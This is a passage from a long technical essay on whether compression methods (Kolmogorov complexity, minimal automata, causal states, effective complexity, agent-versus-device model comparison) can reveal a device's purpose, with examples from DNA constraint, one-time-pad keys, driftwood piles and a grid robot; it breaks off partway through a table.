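The more genetically distant two species are, the less protected DNA they share. Humans share about 111 million letters of it with horses, but only about 69 million with mice, whose DNA has changed more. Rands and colleagues attribute this to stretches of DNA gaining and losing functions over time. They estimate that half of the protected DNA that doesn't encode proteins has gained or lost protection in roughly the last 130 million years. By extrapolating back to a genetic distance of zero, they estimate that 8.2 per cent of the human genome (range 7.1 to 9.2 per cent) is protected today. They acknowledge that the extrapolation assumes, without formal justification, that the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant.

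Other methods give different figures. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* (2010) compared the human genome with those of 33 other mammals and found constraint in about 7 per cent of it. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* later combined 22 kinds of biochemical and evolutionary evidence to calculate the probability that each position is functional. A third of the genome had a probability above one half, but a different cutoff would have given a different share.

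| What DNA has to do to count | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Take part in at least one biochemical event in at least one type of cell | About 80% |
| Have a probability of being functional above one half, on the combined evidence | 33.3% |
| Be under protection by natural selection in humans today | 8.2% |
| Show constraint in a comparison with 33 other mammals | About 7% |
| Have stayed under protection in both humans and mice since their lineages split | 2.2% |

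Most of the gap between 80 and 8 per cent comes from different definitions of function. A cell may copy a stretch of DNA into RNA even if nothing depends on the copy. ENCODE would count that stretch as functional, but Rands and colleagues would not. They object that ENCODE's approach makes function depend on which experiments someone happens to run and on the statistical cutoffs. Also, if one event in one type of cell is enough for DNA to count as functional, further experiments can raise the functional share but never lower it.

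The evolutionary definition can miss functions too. Selection protects only what affects survival and reproduction, and comparisons between distant species overlook functions that arose recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) found regulatory DNA that selection protects specifically in primates, and evidence that mutations in it still harm people. This fits Rands and colleagues' explanation for their falling figures.

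ENCODE's definition of a functional element has become more demanding. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) defines functional elements as stretches of DNA that specify a molecular product, or a biochemical activity with a role in regulating genes or the genome. Showing that a stretch has biochemical activity is therefore not enough, because researchers must also show that the activity contributes to regulation.

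Evolutionary constraint matters to the dispute about circularity because biologists can measure it without deciding what each stretch of DNA is supposed to do. Mutations have been disabling parts of genomes for millions of years, which amounts to an ablation experiment in which the behaviour that had to survive was reproduction. Biologists can therefore learn that a stretch matters before they know why. Rands and colleagues estimate that about 70 million letters of constrained DNA lie outside the known kinds of functional element they considered. On Wright's analysis, those letters probably have a selected purpose, but nobody yet knows what it is.

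An archaeologist could try the same reasoning on the hundred or so Roman dodecahedra. The features they all share are more likely to have mattered than their sizes, which vary. But the inference is weaker than it is for DNA, because nobody knows how much the shape of a dodecahedron would have varied if the makers had no use for it and were only copying one another. Biologists know roughly how much a stretch of DNA would have changed without natural selection preserving it.

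## Whether any compression is neutral about purpose

Unlike a biologist studying DNA, someone with an unknown device usually can't rely on natural selection to have tested its parts, so they have to hope that the device can be compressed without assuming a purpose. Several methods look promising, and for each we can ask whether the procedure depends on a judgement about purpose and whether the result reveals a purpose.

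### Lossless compression and the choice of language

Lossless compression preserves every part of a blueprint, so it requires no judgment about which parts matter. For the same reason, we can learn little from the compressed version about which parts do. Vitányi points out in *Meaningful Information* that the shortest program for an object contains no redundancy, so every bit of it is information, but that this leaves open whether the information is meaningful. If the blueprint records the scratches on a casing, the shortest program needs the bits for the scratches as much as those for the motor. A compressor can show that two parts are alike or that one is predictable from another, but not whether either is essential.

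A view about purpose could still enter through the choice of description language. The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing languages to a constant, but for a single device that constant can decide whether the device counts as compressible. For any universal computer $U$ and any blueprint $x$, however irregular, we can build a second computer that prints $x$ when its program begins with 0 and runs the rest of the program on $U$ when it begins with 1. On the new computer, the complexity of $x$ is one bit, while every other object's complexity is only one bit higher than on $U$.

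Nobody would honestly choose this computer, but milder versions are common. Design software often includes a library of standard parts such as gears, springs and valves. A machine made of gears has a shorter description in that software than an equally regular object made of something else, and the gears are in the library because people find them useful. A short description is therefore partly a sign that the device resembles things people already make for a purpose. Dembski's description of the flagellum had the same fault, since it used the words "motor" and "propeller".

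In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) makes the more radical claim that there is no objective notion of complexity. He wants to explain why learners that prefer simple explanations tend to predict well. In his formalism, a fact is the set of possible states of the world in which it is true. A vocabulary is a collection of facts, and a statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true at once. The complexity of a behaviour is the number of facts in the shortest statement that describes it.

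Suppose a panel has two switches and so four possible states. If the vocabulary contains only "the left switch is up" and "the right switch is up", we need two facts to state that both are up. But four states form $2^4 = 16$ sets. A vocabulary that contains all of them includes the set whose only member is the state with both switches up, so one fact is enough. This works for every statement, because the states in which all its facts hold also form a set, which the full vocabulary contains. Bennett calls a restricted vocabulary an abstraction layer, and he concludes that every behaviour has the same complexity without one.

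His proof needs a small repair. He defines two statements as equivalent when exactly the same statements contain them, but by that definition a statement is equivalent only to itself. The argument works if "equivalent" means true in the same states, which is the property the proof uses.

A more important limitation is that Bennett counts facts instead of bits. Choosing one fact from a vocabulary of 16 takes four bits if all the facts have names of equal length. A panel of 100 switches has $2^{100}$ states, so the full vocabulary contains $2^{2^{100}}$ facts, and naming one of them takes $2^{100}$ bits. Everything is equally simple in this vocabulary only in the sense that everything takes one word of that length. Kolmogorov complexity includes the length of the words, and by the counting argument, no language has short descriptions for more than a small fraction of blueprints. Bennett's result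 therefore doesn't carry over to Kolmogorov complexity.

Grünwald and Vitányi also argue for restricting the choice of language to universal languages. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a universal computer can carry out any procedure that someone could follow mechanically. They argue that this makes universal computers essentially the only reasonable basis for describing objects. If they are right, the invariance theorem applies to any reasonable choice of language.

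Bennett also argues that goals shape abstraction layers, and this part of his argument fits the design software example better. Real vocabularies are finite, so some behaviours take more facts to describe than others. People design computer languages to express what they need to express, and he thinks natural selection favours organisms whose ways of representing the world suit many tasks. In his view, such vocabularies give short forms to weak constraints, meaning those that leave many possibilities open. The weakness of a constraint, rather than its short form, helps a learner cope with new cases. His argument for this is brief and partly speculative, and he does not present it as a theorem.

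If he is right, purposes have influenced nearly every language an investigator is likely to use. But these are the purposes of the people who designed the language, or they reflect the needs of the species that evolved to think in it. The investigator can run gzip on a blueprint without knowing what the device is for, so using lossless compression as evidence of purpose is not circular. However, if the ranking of devices changes from one reasonable language to another, it is poor evidence of anything about the devices.

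### The smallest automaton

We could preserve everything the device does, rather than everything in the blueprint, and look for the smallest machine that does the same things. This problem has an exact answer for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read symbols one at a time. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

Suppose an automaton reads zeros and ones and has four states, numbered 0 to 3. A one moves it to the next state, or from state 3 back to state 0, and a zero leaves it where it is. The automaton therefore counts ones modulo 4, so its state is the remainder after dividing the number of ones by four. A lamp is on in states 0 and 2, when the number of ones so far is even.

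To shrink this machine, we ask which differences between past inputs could ever affect the lamp. Suppose one copy of the machine has read a single 1 and another has read three 1s. Both lamps are off. If we feed both copies the same symbols, including $k$ more 1s, the totals become $1+k$ and $3+k$, which are either both even or both odd. The lamps will never differ, so we can merge states 1 and 3. We can merge states 0 and 2 for the same reason. We can't merge the two remaining states, because the lamp is on in one and off in the other.

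The general result is the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two input histories are equivalent if no continuation, including an empty one, leads to different outputs. The smallest automaton has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. An automaton with fewer states would be in the same state after two histories from different groups, so it would respond identically to every continuation, and at least one of its responses would be wrong. The smallest automaton is also unique, apart from the names of its states.

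We merged the machine's states without assuming anything about what it is for, but we had already decided that the lamp was its output. If the machine also drives a dial with four positions, one for each state, an observer can tell states 1 and 3 apart, and all four states are necessary.

The number of outputs doesn't determine how many states a mechanism needs. We could replace the lamp and dial with a single bell that rings only in state 0. The bell is silent in both state 1 and state 3, but another 1 in the input would make it ring from state 3 and not from state 1. Similar continuations of the input separate every other pair of states, so the bell needs all four states even though, like the lamp, it has only two conditions.

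The inputs matter too. If ones arrive only in pairs and we check the lamp only after each pair, we will always find it on, and a machine with one state would do just as well.

| Inputs | Outputs | States in the smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Ones in pairs, with a check after each pair | Lamp | 1 |
| Any zeros and ones | Lamp | 2 |
| Any zeros and ones | Bell in state 0 | 4 |
| Any zeros and ones | Lamp and four-position dial | 4 |

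An investigator could choose the inputs and outputs (the interface) without guessing at the machine's purpose, by recording whatever the available instruments detect. But a sensitive enough instrument would detect that the machine's gears wear down slightly with each step. If the amount of wear counts as an output, the machine never returns to an earlier state, and no two states can be merged. In practice, the investigator has to exclude some outputs, and the calculation doesn't determine which.

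Even with a fixed interface, the smallest automaton doesn't show which physical parts can be removed. A four-state counter needs two bits of memory. If an engineer represents the states as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the lamp depends only on the right-hand bit, which changes whenever a one arrives, whatever the left-hand bit is. Anyone who cares only about the lamp can remove the left-hand bit.

Another engineer might represent the same four states as 00, 01, 11 and 10. The lamp is then on when the two bits match, and when a one arrives, the new value of each bit depends on the old value of the other. Removing either bit would stop the lamp from working properly. Both counters reduce to the same two-state automaton, but only the first has a part we can take out. To use the smaller automaton in the second case, we would have to build a different circuit.

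### Causal states

Someone watching an unknown device may not control its inputs, and the device may behave partly at random. Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, extends the idea of equivalent histories to this case. Two histories of observations belong to the same group when they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next:

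$$\overleftarrow{s} \sim \overleftarrow{s}' \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \Pr(\overrightarrow{S} \mid \overleftarrow{s}) = \Pr(\overrightarrow{S} \mid \overleftarrow{s}')$$

Here $\overleftarrow{s}$ and $\overleftarrow{s}'$ are two possible pasts and $\overrightarrow{S}$ is the whole future. The groups are the process's causal states. If their probabilities are $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the statistical complexity of the process is

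$$C_\mu = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This is the average number of bits we need to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that no other grouping of histories uses less memory and predicts as well as the causal states. A grouping that combines histories implying different futures loses information about the future, so it predicts worse. A grouping that predicts equally well must therefore keep each of its groups inside a single causal state. The group then determines the causal state, so storing the group takes at least as much memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that the causal states are the only grouping that achieves this minimum, except possibly on histories with zero probability.

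We can try this on the four-state counter by feeding it a zero or a one with equal probability on every tick. The dial either stays where it is or moves on by one, so an observer needs to know only its current position. That gives four equally likely causal states and a statistical complexity of two bits.

If an observer sees only the lamp, its record looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses, because the lamp changes with probability one half on each tick, whatever happened before. Every history implies the same probabilities for the future, so there is only one causal state and the statistical complexity is zero. If the observer also records the inputs, the lamp's current state becomes useful again, because it determines how the lamp will respond to the next input.

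| What the observer records | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 1 | 0 bits |
| The lamp and the inputs | 2 | 1 bit |
| The dial | 4 | 2 bits |

All three observers are watching the same counter, and their analyses are all correct. In information bottleneck terms, each observer has used the future of the recorded variables as the relevance variable. The observer who records only the lamp would conclude that the device has no memory, although it has two bits.

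How much information the observer needs also depends on how far ahead it wants to predict. Suppose the input is always one and the bell rings on every fourth tick. To predict all future rings, the observer needs to know which of four positions the cycle has reached, which takes two bits. To predict only the next tick, it needs to know only whether the bell is about to ring, which takes about 0.81 bits on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe causal states as optimal for the hardest task, predicting futures of every length.

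The developers of computational mechanics wanted a method that lets a process "describe itself" without prior assumptions about its structure. But they acknowledge that anyone who prefers simpler models must first decide what the model should do, and they chose accurate prediction. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces the theory's notion of structure to the question of how to predict a process optimally. Like a bridge engineer's choice of which wind measurements to keep, the choice of prediction reflects what the investigator wants, not what the process is for.

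Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, explain more exactly what the observer contributes. They imagine being given a beaker of black goo that sometimes moves by itself and being asked to predict what will make it quiver. The investigators can X-ray the goo, photograph it or attach voltmeters, and they choose their starting variables according to what interests them and what they can measure. After that, the causal states depend only on how the goo behaves. If the recorded variables leave out something that affects their future, the method shows that the investigators need more information about the past. If two readings always lead to the same future, the method merges them. Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions," because different starting variables generally lead to different causal states.

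Shalizi and Moore's analysis of a cubic centimetre of argon shows how little the result may have to do with purpose. At fixed temperature and pressure, and with a fixed number of atoms, the gas's total internal energy still fluctuates slightly. They calculate that specifying this energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87 per cent) help to predict its future value when observations are a millisecond apart. A complete description of the atoms takes about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, and only half of that information helps to predict what the atoms will do, even when observations are a nanosecond apart.

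Replacing the complete description of argon with its energy is a lossy compression that discards almost all the detail but keeps a quantity whose present value predicts its future value unusually well. Shalizi and Moore define emergence by this kind of improvement, but treating it as a sign of purpose would imply that argon has a purpose.

The method also needs a device that does something, preferably many times. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the exact probabilities are known and don't change over time, although people can estimate causal states from enough data. A Roman dodecahedron on a museum shelf gives the same observation every day so, like a brick, it has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero.

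### Separating structure from noise

Other methods are meant to divide the information in a single object into a meaningful part and an accidental part. Vitányi traces the idea to a 1974 proposal by Kolmogorov. His example is a series of astronomical observations. The meaningful part of its description gives the laws of gravity and the settings for this particular system, and the accidental part gives the measurement errors.

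In the simplest version, the meaningful part is a set $S$ of strings that includes the string $x$ we want to describe. We can describe $x$ in two steps, by first describing the set and then giving the position of $x$ in a list of its members. The second step takes about $\log_2 |S|$ bits, where $|S|$ is the number of members. A set is a good model of $x$ if this two-step description is about as short as the shortest description of any kind:

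$$K(S) + \log_2 |S| \approx K(x)$$

This condition alone isn't enough, because the set whose only member is $x$ always satisfies it, and using that set would count every detail of $x$ as meaningful. We therefore choose the set with the smallest $K(S)$ among those that satisfy the condition, which is called the minimal sufficient statistic. Its complexity measures the structure in $x$, and $\log_2|S|$ measures the noise. Vitányi mainly studies a more general version in which the meaningful part is a computable function instead of a set, and the function's size is called the sophistication of $x$.

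Suppose $x$ records 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. Grünwald and Vitányi's result for biased coins implies that such a record typically takes about $1{,}000 \times h(0.1)$, or 469 bits, plus a comparatively small number more. If the length is known, the model takes only a few bits to state the bias. The 469 bits specify which tosses happened to land heads.

Counting the heads gives almost the same division. According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, the number of heads in such a record is a sufficient statistic for the bias, meaning it contains all the record's information about the bias. If there are 100 heads, we can state that number in about ten bits, then use about 464 more bits to identify the record among all those with 100 heads.

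This division seems sensible, since someone studying the coin would keep the bias and discard the order of the tosses. It came from finding the shortest description, so no one had to say what the coin was for.

### The one-time-pad key

The same method gives a much less sensible answer for a cryptographic key. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a secret random string of bits as long as the message, which they never reuse. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a one and leaves the rest unchanged. The receiver repeats the process to recover the message. If an eavesdropper intercepts a 1,000-bit text, exactly one key could have produced it from each possible 1,000-bit message. If all keys are equally likely, the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length.

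The shortest description of a 1,000-bit key is almost certainly about 1,000 bits long. Its minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which takes very few bits to describe once we know the length. Vitányi notes that such strings have a sophistication of about zero. The method therefore counts practically the whole key as noise.

| 1,000-bit string | Model | Structure | Noise |
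|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten | Independent tosses with this bias | A few bits | About 469 bits |
| One-time-pad key | All strings of this length | A few bits | About 1,000 bits |

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the information in the model "valuable" and the rest "useless". These labels are the wrong way round for the key. If we used the biased coin's record as a key, it would flip only about 10 per cent of the message's bits. An eavesdropper would see the other 90 per cent unchanged, though without knowing which they were. The key works because it has no such regularity for a compressor to find.

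A defender of the method could reply that the model does capture something about the key's purpose. "Any string of 1,000 random bits" is a good specification for making a key, and until the sender and receiver agree on one, any such string would do. But once they share a key, its particular bits matter, because a receiver who kept the model and replaced the noise with fresh random bits would decode the message as gibberish.

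The opposite mistake is possible with very regular behaviour. Vitányi gives the example of a string that consists of 10 repeated 13 times. The model describes the repeating pattern, and the number 13 counts as accidental because he imagines that somebody stopped recording at an arbitrary moment. A church clock striking noon produces a similar record, a strike and a pause repeated 12 times. The same analysis would treat the number of strikes as accidental, even though people use it to tell the time.

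### Effective complexity and what the observer already knows

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a closely related measure called effective complexity. They describe an object's regularities with an ensemble, which is a set of possible objects and their probabilities. According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), the effective complexity of a string is the Kolmogorov complexity of the ensemble of which the string is a typical member. The paper also reports that Gell-Mann and Lloyd accepted that the measure is subjective, because the observer decides what counts as a regularity.

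They did suggest a way to narrow the choice. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) explains that they defined the total information of an ensemble as its complexity plus its entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to pick out one member. They preferred the ensemble with the least total information and, among ensembles that tie, the one with the least complexity. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010), in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, put this into a precise form:

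$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \min\{K(E) : x \text{ is typical of } E \text{ and } K(E) + H(E) \le K(x) + \Delta\}$$

Here $E$ is a computable ensemble, $H(E)$ is its entropy, and $\Delta$ is the number of bits by which the two-part description may exceed the shortest one. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) describes $\mathcal{E}(x)$ as the complexity of the simplest "good theory" for $x$.

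The tolerance $\Delta$ can determine whether something counts as structure. Suppose a coin lands heads 45 per cent of the time. Taking this bias into account saves only about seven bits over 1,000 tosses, not counting the bits needed to state the bias. With a tolerance of ten bits, we would choose the simpler theory that the coin is fair and treat the bias as noise. A casino might still want to count the bias as structure, because it could affect profits.

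Gell-Mann and Lloyd noticed a more general problem, "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" Ay and colleagues, who quote this, had previously proved that there are exceptions, since some strings have high effective complexity, but they show that it's true of typical long outputs of any stationary process, meaning one whose statistics don't change over time. If the tolerance grows in proportion to the length of the string, the effective complexity grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the length. Long outputs of a fair coin, a biased coin and a much more elaborate random source are then all effectively simple.

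To avoid this, Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed restricting the ensembles to those that fit what the observer already knows. Ay and colleagues include this knowledge in their definition as a constraint, which they describe as subjective. Suppose an observer of the one-time pad has both the encrypted message and the original, and considers only ensembles in which every key decrypts the message correctly. Only one key does, so the effective complexity rises from a few bits to about 1,000, and the whole key now counts as structure. The effective complexity rose, even though the string hasn't changed, because the observer added a constraint based on what the string is for.

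The philosopher James McAllister objects to effective complexity on related grounds. According to *Effective Complexity* (2020), a response to him, he argues that an object has no unique set of relevant regularities and therefore no unique effective complexity, so Kolmogorov complexity is a better measure of its information content. For example, a century of daily temperatures contains a yearly cycle, a slow trend and short spells of warm or cold weather. A climate scientist might count the trend as the regularity and the spells as noise, while someone planning next week's harvest might do the reverse.

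Ay and colleagues' definition partly answers McAllister's objection, because it assigns a definite value once an investigator has fixed the computer, the tolerance, the standard of typicality and any constraints. The investigator can fix all of these without thinking about purpose. The objection remains strong against anyone who reads the result as *the* set of regularities that matter. For the weather records, the definition may well put the cycle, the trend and the pattern of warm and cold spells into a single theory, because each shortens the description. In that case, it doesn't favour the climate scientist's interests over the farmer's.

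Looking for the rare objects that have a lot of structure and little noise is probably not a reliable way to find purpose. Vitányi proves that there are strings in which almost all the information is meaningful, so that the simplest explanation of such a string is the string itself. Kolmogorov doubted that these strings occur in nature if their complexity is high, since only a complicated random process could produce them. An investigator who found one would therefore have good reason to wonder where it came from. But no program can compute the sophistication of every string, so the investigator might never be able to confirm the discovery. Also, the two most useful examples here, the key and the striking clock, have hardly any structure in this sense.

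### Neutral compression and essential parts

Some compression is neutral about purpose. People who agree on an interface can calculate the same smallest automaton for the four-state counter even if they disagree about what the counter is for. If they record the same variables, they will also find the same causal states. Neither calculation requires anyone to rank the outputs by importance.

That is also why neither calculation identifies the essential parts. If the interface includes both the lamp and the dial, the smallest automaton has four states, whether the maker wanted the dial and added the lamp as decoration or the reverse. If the dial is the decoration, we might want to say that the difference between states 1 and 3 is inessential. The calculation gives that answer only if we remove the dial from the interface, and nothing in the calculation justifies removing it.

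A better compressor wouldn't reveal whether a string has a purpose, because identical strings would still get the same score. This is true of an evolved rule and an identical random one. It is also true of a one-time-pad key and an identical record of coin tosses, although only the key has a designed purpose. The investigator needs evidence from outside the string, such as an encrypted message that the string decrypts into readable text.

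This argument doesn't apply in the same way to ascribed purpose. If two devices behave identically in every situation, the same goal can be ascribed to both equally well, and a sufficiently complete record of their behaviour could in principle show whether ascribing that goal helps an observer predict them.

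## Comparing a purpose with a mechanical description

If assuming that a device has a goal helps an observer predict its behaviour, the assumption may also make that behaviour shorter to describe. This suggests a way to repair the compression test. An investigator lists many possible purposes and counts the bits needed to describe the behaviour as an attempt to achieve each one. The investigator then counts the bits in a mechanical description, which states how the device responds to its inputs without mentioning a goal. If one of the purposes gives the shortest description, that is evidence for it. The investigator does not need to know the purpose beforehand, and a crystal no longer passes just by being regular, because a mechanical description captures its regularity at least as well.

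### Real patterns

The idea of judging a goal by how much it compresses goes back to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett wanted to explain in what sense beliefs and desires are real, and he began with pictures made of 900 dots, each showing five black squares with some of the dots changed at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find it.

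He describes a noisy picture by stating the pattern and then listing the exceptions. This description is short when there are few exceptions, but identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing 225 exceptions, a quarter of the dots, would take more than 2,000. An efficient code for the noise needs only about $900 \times h(0.25)$, or 730 bits, where $h$ is the function from the example of the switches. That is fewer than the 900 bits needed to record every dot separately, so the squares are a real pattern even in a picture with a quarter of its dots wrong.

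Two observers can find different patterns in the same series of dots. One might settle for a simple pattern and treat the rest as noise, while the other finds a more complicated pattern that leaves less noise. Dennett counted both patterns as real if both observers could make money by betting on the next dot. He thought the same could happen with people. Two interpretations of a woman's beliefs and desires might both predict her well over many years yet disagree about some of her most important decisions, and there might be no deeper fact about which is right. On this view, the repaired test could work correctly and still end in a tie between two purposes.

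One of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid in which each cell is on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. People have shown how to build a universal computer from these cells, so some enormous arrangement of them could play chess. Dennett cites an estimate of about $10^{13}$ cells for a self-reproducing machine that contains such a computer. If each cell were one millimetre wide, the machine would need a screen about three kilometres across.

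An observer who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This saves a huge amount of computation, but it needn't shorten the description of what happens, because the rule and the starting arrangement already determine everything. The chess interpretation predicts only some of it, with occasional errors. An investigator who counts only bits, and not computing time, could therefore miss the main advantage of treating the arrangement as a chess player.

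The observer also needs a way to read the cells as chess moves. With a long enough look-up table, someone could read a chess game into the grains of sand on a beach, but the table would contain the game. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having that pattern. When a system is a good instance of the pattern, a short program can interpret it. The length of that program should count towards the length of any description of a purpose that depends on it.

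### The driftwood pile

A more direct precursor of the repaired test is *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024), a conversation among Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth. Kumar wanted to know what about a thing itself, apart from its history, gives it a function. They discuss a philosophers' thought experiment in which an exact duplicate of a living person forms in a swamp by coincidence. The duplicate's heart pumps blood, but on Wright's analysis it has no function, because natural selection never favoured it for doing so. Kumar thinks this analysis misses what makes functions interesting.

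Petersen suggested a simpler case, in which he spends decades collecting a pile of driftwood pieces that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. He asked whether the pieces are supposed to fit together. Wentworth answered that they are when they're in the pile, but not when they're scattered among all the other driftwood in the world. He said a pile that washed ashore by chance would have this purpose too, because it would still look like someone had chosen the pieces to fit. As the pile spreads out, chance becomes a better explanation and the case for a purpose weakens.

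Petersen agreed that the pile is suspiciously compressible, but objected that a rock is compressible too and nobody concludes that it has a purpose. Wentworth replied that the form of the shortest program matters. Sometimes the shortest program that generates some data looks like this:

$$\arg\max_x\ \text{objective}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{constraints}(x)$$

Such a program finds the $x$ that scores highest on the objective while satisfying the constraints. Wentworth says that if this program is much shorter than any program of another form, the data are well modelled as the result of optimising for that objective.

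Suppose, for illustration, that we have a catalogue of the shapes of a million pieces of driftwood, and the pile contains 50 of them. Listing the 50 takes about 782 bits. A program that searches the catalogue for the 50 pieces that fit together most tightly might take 300 bits, which saves about 480. If the pile is only one of the million tightest-fitting selections, we need about 20 more bits to say which one. Wentworth makes a similar allowance, because optimised things are seldom the best possible. For an ordinary pile, the search would return the wrong pieces and save nothing.

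Without the catalogue, the program has nothing to choose from. We could still describe the pieces with a short program that specifies a sphere and the lines along which to cut it, but that program doesn't maximise anything. Wentworth admitted that his claim about the driftwood was nontrivial, and it depends heavily on what we already know about the available wood.

Petersen also objected that the laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe may be the best way to compress everything, including rocks, driftwood and people. If so, a purpose would never give the shortest description. Wentworth answered by measuring compression given background knowledge $b$. In the usual notation, $K(x \mid b)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $b$ as input. We then ask how much a purpose shortens the description of a thing for someone who already has $b$.

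Wentworth pointed out that physics can be written as an optimisation. Physicists can derive the path of a falling stone from the principle of least action, which in simple cases selects the path that minimises a certain quantity. If any optimisation counted as a purpose, the stone would have one. But somebody who already knows physics learns nothing new from the principle of least action, so a further optimisation counts only if that person can learn something from it that the known physics leaves open.

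This answers both objections, but it makes the result depend on the observer. Someone who knew the exact initial conditions and could calculate all their consequences could not shorten their description any further by citing a purpose. Kumar welcomed a measure that is objective once we fix a starting point, such as a particular mind or culture. Two people with different background knowledge can disagree about a device's purpose and both be right by this measure.

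### What a purpose says about a trained network

Wentworth also offered a more realistic example, a neural network trained to play Go. Such a network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which look arbitrary when listed. Petersen suggested instead sending a description of the network's layers and training objective, which would nearly be enough to recover the weights. Wentworth corrected him slightly, saying that the weights would still look quite random given this description, because training usually starts from random weights, but that the remaining part would be true noise.

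It is unclear how many bits this saves. If the initial weights were truly random, quoting them could take as many bits as quoting the trained ones. The saving would then have to come from how few settings of the weights play Go well, since someone who knows the purpose can ignore most of the others. Wolfram's automata for doubling a pattern were a small example of this, where knowing the purpose saved 31 of the 43 bits needed to identify a rule.

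If the initial weights came from a pseudo-random generator, a much shorter message could reproduce the network exactly by giving the generator's starting number and the training program. But this program describes how the network was made, and it includes the goal because the designers put it there. Someone who found the network without knowing its history would have to work out the training program.

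### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already built a version of the comparison that a computer can carry out, in *Agents and Devices*. They consider a system that receives an input and gives an output at each step. A device hypothesis directly specifies how likely each output is, given what has happened so far. Under an agent hypothesis, the system has a goal, expressed as a function that scores what happens, and its outputs are predicted from which actions would best achieve that goal.

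They take a weighted average of all the device hypotheses, $M_d$, and another of all the agent hypotheses, $M_g$. Each gives a probability for the recorded outputs, given the inputs. They also give the two classes equal probability at the start, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

This is a comparison of description lengths, because a code designed for a set of probabilities uses about $k$ bits for an outcome with probability $2^{-k}$. If the record takes $L_d$ bits under the device hypotheses and $L_g$ bits under the agent hypotheses, the odds that the system is an agent are $2^{L_d - L_g}$ to 1, so they double with each bit saved by describing the system in terms of goals.

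In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a small maze that contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The experimenters choose its moves. A device can respond only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. There are four possible last moves and six possible things in front (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons), so a device has 24 situations to respond to. An agent's goal is to reach a particular balloon. It knows the maze and usually makes the best move, but makes some other move with a fixed probability, which the method treats as unknown.

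Orseau and colleagues report their results in natural-logarithm units. In bits, the description lengths are as follows.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
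| Switched to the green balloon partway | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device |

The third result shows that a system can waste a lot of effort and still count as having a goal. The blue balloon is difficult to reach, and a device that responded only to its immediate surroundings would rarely get there. The fourth result required allowing agents to change goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent description took 132.9 bits, which is longer than the device description.

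Listing 100 moves one by one takes 200 bits, at two bits a move, so neither description compresses the random record. The method still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it assumes that one of the two classes is right. An investigator therefore needs to check that the preferred description is shorter than the raw record.

The conclusion also depends on the equal starting probabilities. The straight run to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 944 to 1. If only one moving thing in a thousand had a goal, the probability of a goal after seeing that run would be slightly less than one half.

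In one experiment, the triangle also followed the walls, turning whenever it met one, and the method classified it as a device. The method could not have assigned it the goal "avoid walls" because that was not among the four goals, although Orseau and colleagues admit that someone might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

### Paths across a grid

A larger grid shows why citing a goal can shorten a description. Suppose an observer watches a robot on an empty 32-by-32 grid. The robot starts ten cells to the left of a certain cell and ten cells below it, and reaches that cell in 20 moves, each to the right or up. The observer knows where the robot started and how many moves it made. Listing the moves takes 40 bits.

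To describe the path using a goal, we first name the goal. There are 1,024 cells, so this takes ten bits. We then say which shortest path the robot took. It made ten moves in each direction, in some order, so the number of possible paths is

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

Choosing one takes about 17.5 bits, for a total of 27.5 bits, not counting the planner, which is the part of the description that computes which paths are shortest.

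A mechanical description can specify that the robot uses only two perpendicular directions. There are four such pairs, so naming one takes two bits. Each of the 20 moves then takes one bit, for a total of 22 bits. The mechanical description is shorter than the purpose-based one, even though the robot took a shortest path to the cell.

Suppose we see ten such paths to the same goal from different sides. To describe them by their purpose, we specify the goal once and use 17.5 bits for each route, for a total of about 185 bits plus the length of the planner. The mechanical description takes 22 bits for each path, or 220 bits in total.

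| Description | One path | Ten paths |
|---|---|---|
| Quote every move | 40 | 400 |
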